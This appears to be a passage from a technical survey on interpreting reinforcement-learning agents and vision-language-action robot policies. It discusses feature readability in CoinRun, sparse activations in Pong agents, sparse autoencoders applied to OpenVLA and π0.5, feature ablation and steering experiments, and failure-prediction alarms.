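Readability and success on unseen levels both rose a lot, but not always together. From 100 to 1,000 training levels, success rose by 11 points while readability did not improve. The raters also disagreed about how many features were readable. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5 percent of the features readable and the other 8.75 percent.

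Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven" and list flaws in the test. The raters could partly guess the number of training levels from how smoothly the value function changed, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Another problem is that a feature lost marks if the value function relied on background objects, and an agent that relies on the background will usually do badly on new levels. Some of the link between readability and generalisation therefore comes from how readability was scored.

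One of their experiments suggested that the hypothesis needs refining. To see what a neuron responds to, they adjusted an image of random noise to activate that neuron more strongly. Beyond the first layer, this produced only clouds of colour. Retraining the agent on randomly generated artwork did not noticeably improve the images. They suggest that the agent could still find objects from small groups of pixels, so variety may have to be judged by what the task requires.

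Later studies have tested parts of this account. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 levels. In every environment, agents trained on more levels performed better on unseen ones, which supports the claim about generalisation but is not evidence about readability. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 maze agents and traced their preference for colour over shape to how they detect the goal, which fits the suggestion about simple visual shortcuts. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studies an agent that collects keys to reach a gem. The agent uses a five-layer network modelled on the CoinRun one, and the paper calls replication in other environments the most critical next step.

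None of these studies varied the number of levels and then rated the features. A proper test would also need a definition of variety. Every game of Pong has the same layout, yet Hausknecht and Stone found filters that responded to the paddle or the ball. This result counts against the hypothesis if variety means new layouts, but not if it means new ball positions.

### A Pong agent that uses a handful of neurons

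A network might also become easier to read if it used fewer neurons. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave PPO agents an encoder of three convolutional layers with random weights and never trained it. The encoder produced 3,136 numbers, and training changed only the layers after it, the first of which had 64 neurons. Norton counted a neuron as active if its average output was above 0.01:

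| Game | Active neurons, random encoder | Active neurons, trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1–3 | 58–64 |
| Pong, with random repeats | 5–11 | 63–64 |
| Breakout | 19–26 | not given |
| Breakout, with random repeats | 17–25 | 52–59 |
| Space Invaders, with random repeats | 42 | 61 |

"Random repeats" means that the game repeated the agent's previous action on 25 percent of steps, which prevents the agent from succeeding with a memorised sequence of moves. For some agents, the percentage started at zero and rose as they improved. In Pong, changing the layer's width to 32 or 128 neurons left the number of active neurons roughly the same. Norton concludes that this number reflects the complexity of the task.

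Zeroing the active neurons reduced every Pong agent's score to −21, the minimum. This result is less informative than it looks, because the remaining neurons output almost nothing. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same input whatever is on the screen, and a policy can't play Pong that way. In the agents with trained encoders, all 64 neurons were active, so the test zeroed the entire layer. Norton also reports that the effect was present after 5 million steps, but at that stage the agents still played only about as well as random play, so their scores could hardly fall.

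The test was more informative in Freeway, where an agent that always moves up earns about 65 percent of the best score. For some Freeway agents, zeroing the active neurons made no difference, so those agents were not using them.

A small set of neurons isn't necessarily readable, because one neuron can carry several features. For example, if a neuron's output were ten times the ball's row plus the paddle's row, an output of 37 would mean row 3 for the ball and row 7 for the paddle, and later layers could separate the two. Each of Norton's neurons is a weighted sum of 3,136 random features. In one agent with three active neurons, Norton could tell which neurons helped to choose actions and which predicted the value, but this doesn't show what they detect on the screen. The information also spreads out again in the next layer, which had between 46 and 57 active neurons in the Pong agents trained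 with random repeats.

A count of neurons can also misstate how much independent information a layer holds. Norton's second measure is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

where the λ values are the variances of the activations along their independent directions. Two unrelated neurons with a variance of 1 each give (1 + 1)² / (1 + 1) = 2. If the second neuron copies the first, all the variance lies in one direction and the ratio is 1.

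In Breakout with random repeats, one agent with a trained encoder had 51 active neurons but a participation ratio of only 3.6, measured one layer later. Agents with random encoders had about 20 active neurons and ratios of 12.6 to 16.7 in the same test. Judged by participation ratio, the agent with more active neurons had the simpler representation. It also scored much higher, 298 against 49 to 63. However, it trained with a 25 percent repeat rate throughout, while the agents with random encoders started without repeats and built up to that rate.

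### How a sparse autoencoder separates mixed features

Matrix factorization worked in CoinRun partly because single channels already responded to single objects. Many networks mix features more thoroughly. Suppose a latent vector with two coordinates has to represent three features that never occur together. It can give each one its own direction, spaced 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

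If only the second feature is present, at strength 2, the latent vector is (−1, 1.73). Both coordinates are active, and neither identifies the feature.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions. It turns a latent vector h into a longer list of numbers z, its code, and then rebuilds h from that code:

z = max(0, A·h + b)

ĥ = c + Σ z(i) · d(i)

Here d(i) is the direction for feature i and has length 1. Training adjusts A, b, c and the directions to minimise

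‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ z(i)

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps the codes small and mostly zero. In the example, the code could describe (−1, 1.73) as 1 unit left and 1.73 units up, a total of 2.73, or as 2 units of the second feature, a total of 2. Both reconstruct the vector exactly, so training favours the single feature, which has the smaller total. Many recent versions drop the second term and keep only the largest few entries of z, often 64.

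This method also avoids the rotation problem described at the start, because if every latent vector rotates, the directions can rotate with them and the loss stays the same. But the loss has no term for balls, paddles or any other human concept, so the features may have no simple meaning.

### A game agent that infers a hidden rule

Few researchers have tried SAEs on agents that learned from reward. In a student paper, DuPlessie applied one to a deep Q network trained on a simple task. The SAE found several readable features and many dead ones, which never activate.

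In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a small transformer that sorts nine shapes into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines the correct bucket for each shape, and the two rules never assign a shape to the same bucket. Triangles, for example, go in bucket 3 under the first rule and bucket 2 under the second. The agent sees only whether the game accepts each move. It first learned from program-generated examples to produce valid moves, then trained on reward for 10,000 episodes.

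A good player tries one rule and switches if the game rejects the first move. In the episodes that Tan and colleagues show, the agent did this. They then trained an SAE with an extra term:

‖h − ĥ‖² + β · Σ z(i) + 0.1 · ‖ℓ − ℓ̂‖²

ℓ is the vector of scores the agent gives its possible actions, and ℓ̂ is their prediction from the code. The new term encourages the SAE to keep information relevant to the agent's choice.

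For each concept, such as "the agent chose bucket 2", they selected every feature that was right at least 80 percent of the times it activated. At least one selected feature was active in 100 percent of the cases where the concept applied, averaged over the four buckets, and in 78.5 percent for shapes. But when at least one of the features selected for a bucket was active, the concept applied only 51.3 percent of the time, because different features made different mistakes.

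Some individual features had a clear interpretation. One activated at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. That move succeeded about half the time, as expected for a first guess between two rules.

The bucket result is partly a product of the method, because the chosen bucket is part of the action and the extra loss term trained the code to predict actions. Tan and colleagues also did not change any features to see whether the agent would behave differently, so their features describe what the agent is doing, but it is unknown whether the agent uses them.

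### Robots that learned from demonstrations

Most of the 2026 research on SAEs in policies is about vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The VLAs discussed here learned mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, not from reward, so their features may differ from those of a reinforcement learning agent. Many experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

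If an SAE captures everything a policy needs, the policy should still work when ĥ replaces h. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee et al., 2026) tested this on two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0.5. The SAEs explained at least 91 percent of the variance in every layer examined. Replacing h with ĥ still cut OpenVLA's success rate from 68.0 percent to about zero at three of four layers and to 34.8 percent at the other. π0.5's success rate stayed above 95 percent at every layer examined.

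Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how OpenVLA and π0.5 produce actions. OpenVLA picks one of 256 values for each part of an action, so a small error can select the wrong value. Failed robots typically stopped moving, then remained stuck because the camera image stayed the same. π0.5 outputs smooth sequences of movements, which tolerate small errors better.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 SAEs on five VLAs and ran experiments covering over 420,000 attempts at tasks. They ran some other tests on ACT, a policy that learned from demonstrations but takes no instructions. They compared SAEs that process each part of the coming action separately with ones that process the average. For π0.5, success was 81 percent with the first kind and 3 percent with the second, although the second also reconstructed its input well. A good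 reconstruction score doesn't show that an SAE has kept what the policy needs. For X-VLA, the order was reversed, at 51 and 80 percent.

### Switching off single features

To avoid this damage, Jin and colleagues changed only the features they wanted to test:

h′ = h + (α − 1) · Σ z(i) · d(i), summed over the chosen features

With α = 0 the features disappear, with α = 1 nothing changes, and whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place. They chose features by first finding key moments in the gripper's path, such as a grasp or a release, and then ranking features by how sharply their activity changed at those moments. They removed one feature at a time and averaged the success rates:

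| Part of the policy | No edit | Features that change at key moments | Features with high average activity | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision and language, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action network, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

The OpenVLA result is the most informative. Removing features with high average activity did much less harm than removing those that changed at key moments, even though removing a more active feature changes the activations more. The size of that change is therefore unlikely to explain the damage on its own. In the action network of π0.5, removing either kind of feature stopped the robot from succeeding at all, which shows that the network depends on these features but gives little evidence of what they mean.

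Turning features up had more specific effects. Scaling one feature in the action network by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average, and scaling another on a different task added 7.2 centimetres. The robot succeeded in all 50 of these trials. The first feature came from the random sample, so the ranking had not identified it as important. Jin and colleagues say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

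Many features seem not to matter individually. In experiments by Grant, Zhao and Wang, removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 percent of concept-task combinations, depending on the model. They suggest that several features represent each concept, so the others can compensate when one is removed.

### Replaying one task during another

Grant, Zhao and Wang also replaced whole activations instead of single features. They recorded a policy's activations during one task, then inserted them while the policy faced a different scene and instruction. π0.5 followed the recorded task's path 99.6 percent of the time. On a real robot arm, it performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, compared with none of 49 when they inserted nothing. When they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

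They conclude that the policy represents a task as a movement towards fixed coordinates rather than as "pick up the cup". The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the numbers, because they inserted the activations at every step into the last two of the action network's 18 layers, which is close to replaying the recorded movements. An arm that replays old movements will go to the old position whether or not the policy normally tracks the object. Without inserted activations, the same policy did go to the moved object.

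Their instruction tests show more clearly how a policy can store information without acting on it. Probes were over 99 percent accurate at identifying which kind of instruction each VLA had received. Yet when told not to do a task, π0.5 completed it in 29 of 30 trials.

### Feature names that predict the wrong direction

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tested feature names more strictly in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, including states such as "bowl grasped" and decisions such as "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true nearly every time the feature activated, and the name had to remain at least 90 percent precise on new episodes.

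On OpenVLA, the names given to SAE features remained valid for new starting positions and for a task not used to train the SAE or choose the names. Individual neurons, random directions and an SAE trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced no valid names. By contrast, an earlier study by Aiden Swann and colleagues classed fewer than 1 in 200 OpenVLA features as general and most of the rest as memorised from particular scenes, according to Ahmed and colleagues. They attribute the difference to the earlier SAE, which processed an average over each frame.

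On OpenVLA, holding decision features at a high value while the robot moved worked for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent, while random features had little effect. This is the strongest evidence here that SAE features can be causal, because the features' names predicted what the robot would do.

On π0.5, raising a feature moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Raising the feature for movement in the positive x direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36 percent to 6 percent. The name was still accurate, since the feature was active when the robot was about to move that way. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal with ordinary probes and attribute it to the way π0.5 encodes decisions.

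These tests covered only decisions. The names given to state features, such as "bowl grasped", passed the descriptive test, but no experiment changed those features to see whether the robot would behave as if it held the bowl.

*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) used SAEs to sort the features of seven robot policies into memorised, reactive and predictive. Policies that generate future images before acting had the clearest predictive features. These labels are descriptive too. A feature counts as predictive if its activity matches later activations or actions, even if the policy doesn't use it to plan.

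SAE features may not be the best choice even as descriptions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for features in a language model that indicate whether a question has an answer. Ordinary probes did better than SAE features on the kind of data used to fit them, and neither transferred reliably to other kinds.

### Warning that a robot is about to fail

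A feature can give a useful warning of failure without being causal. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at ten tasks and trained simple classifiers to predict the outcome. About half the attempts succeeded. The AUROC was 0.81 with SAE features and 0.80 with the original activations. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance.

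Because a warning is useful only if someone can still act on it, Rogers and colleagues restarted the simulator from saved moments to estimate when each failure became unavoidable. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 with SAE features and 0.65 with the original activations, a difference well within the margins of error. With a low alarm threshold, the system caught 88 percent of failures in time but also raised an alarm in 64 percent of successful attempts. Raising the threshold reduced false alarms to 14 percent, but the system then caught only 33 percent of failures in time.

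One feature was highly active when the gripper hovered near a pot without moving it. Of the 30 attempts that activated it most, 29 failed. The difficulty of the task may explain part of this link, because OpenVLA completed the task with two pots 12 percent of the time and one with a book 80 percent of the time. A feature that merely recognised the pots would also predict failure. Rogers and colleagues did not alter the feature, so their results can't show whether it contributes to the failures.

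Ahmed and colleagues built their alarm from named features only. On π0.5 in simulation, it reached an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for an alarm that used all the activations, and it raised false alarms in 3 percent of successful attempts, against 6 percent for the other alarm. These scores are higher than those of Rogers and colleagues partly because the alarm had to recognise a failure that had already begun, which is easier than predicting one. On a real robot, where operators stopped failing attempts within about two seconds, the main version reached an AUROC of only 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another.

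The named features were meant to explain failures as well as detect them. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the one for "gripper near bowl" is not, the system reports that the robot decided to close its gripper too early. A language model turned these reports into short written diagnoses, which had the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. Ahmed and colleagues blame the list of concepts, which did not distinguish some of the stages at which a task can go wrong.
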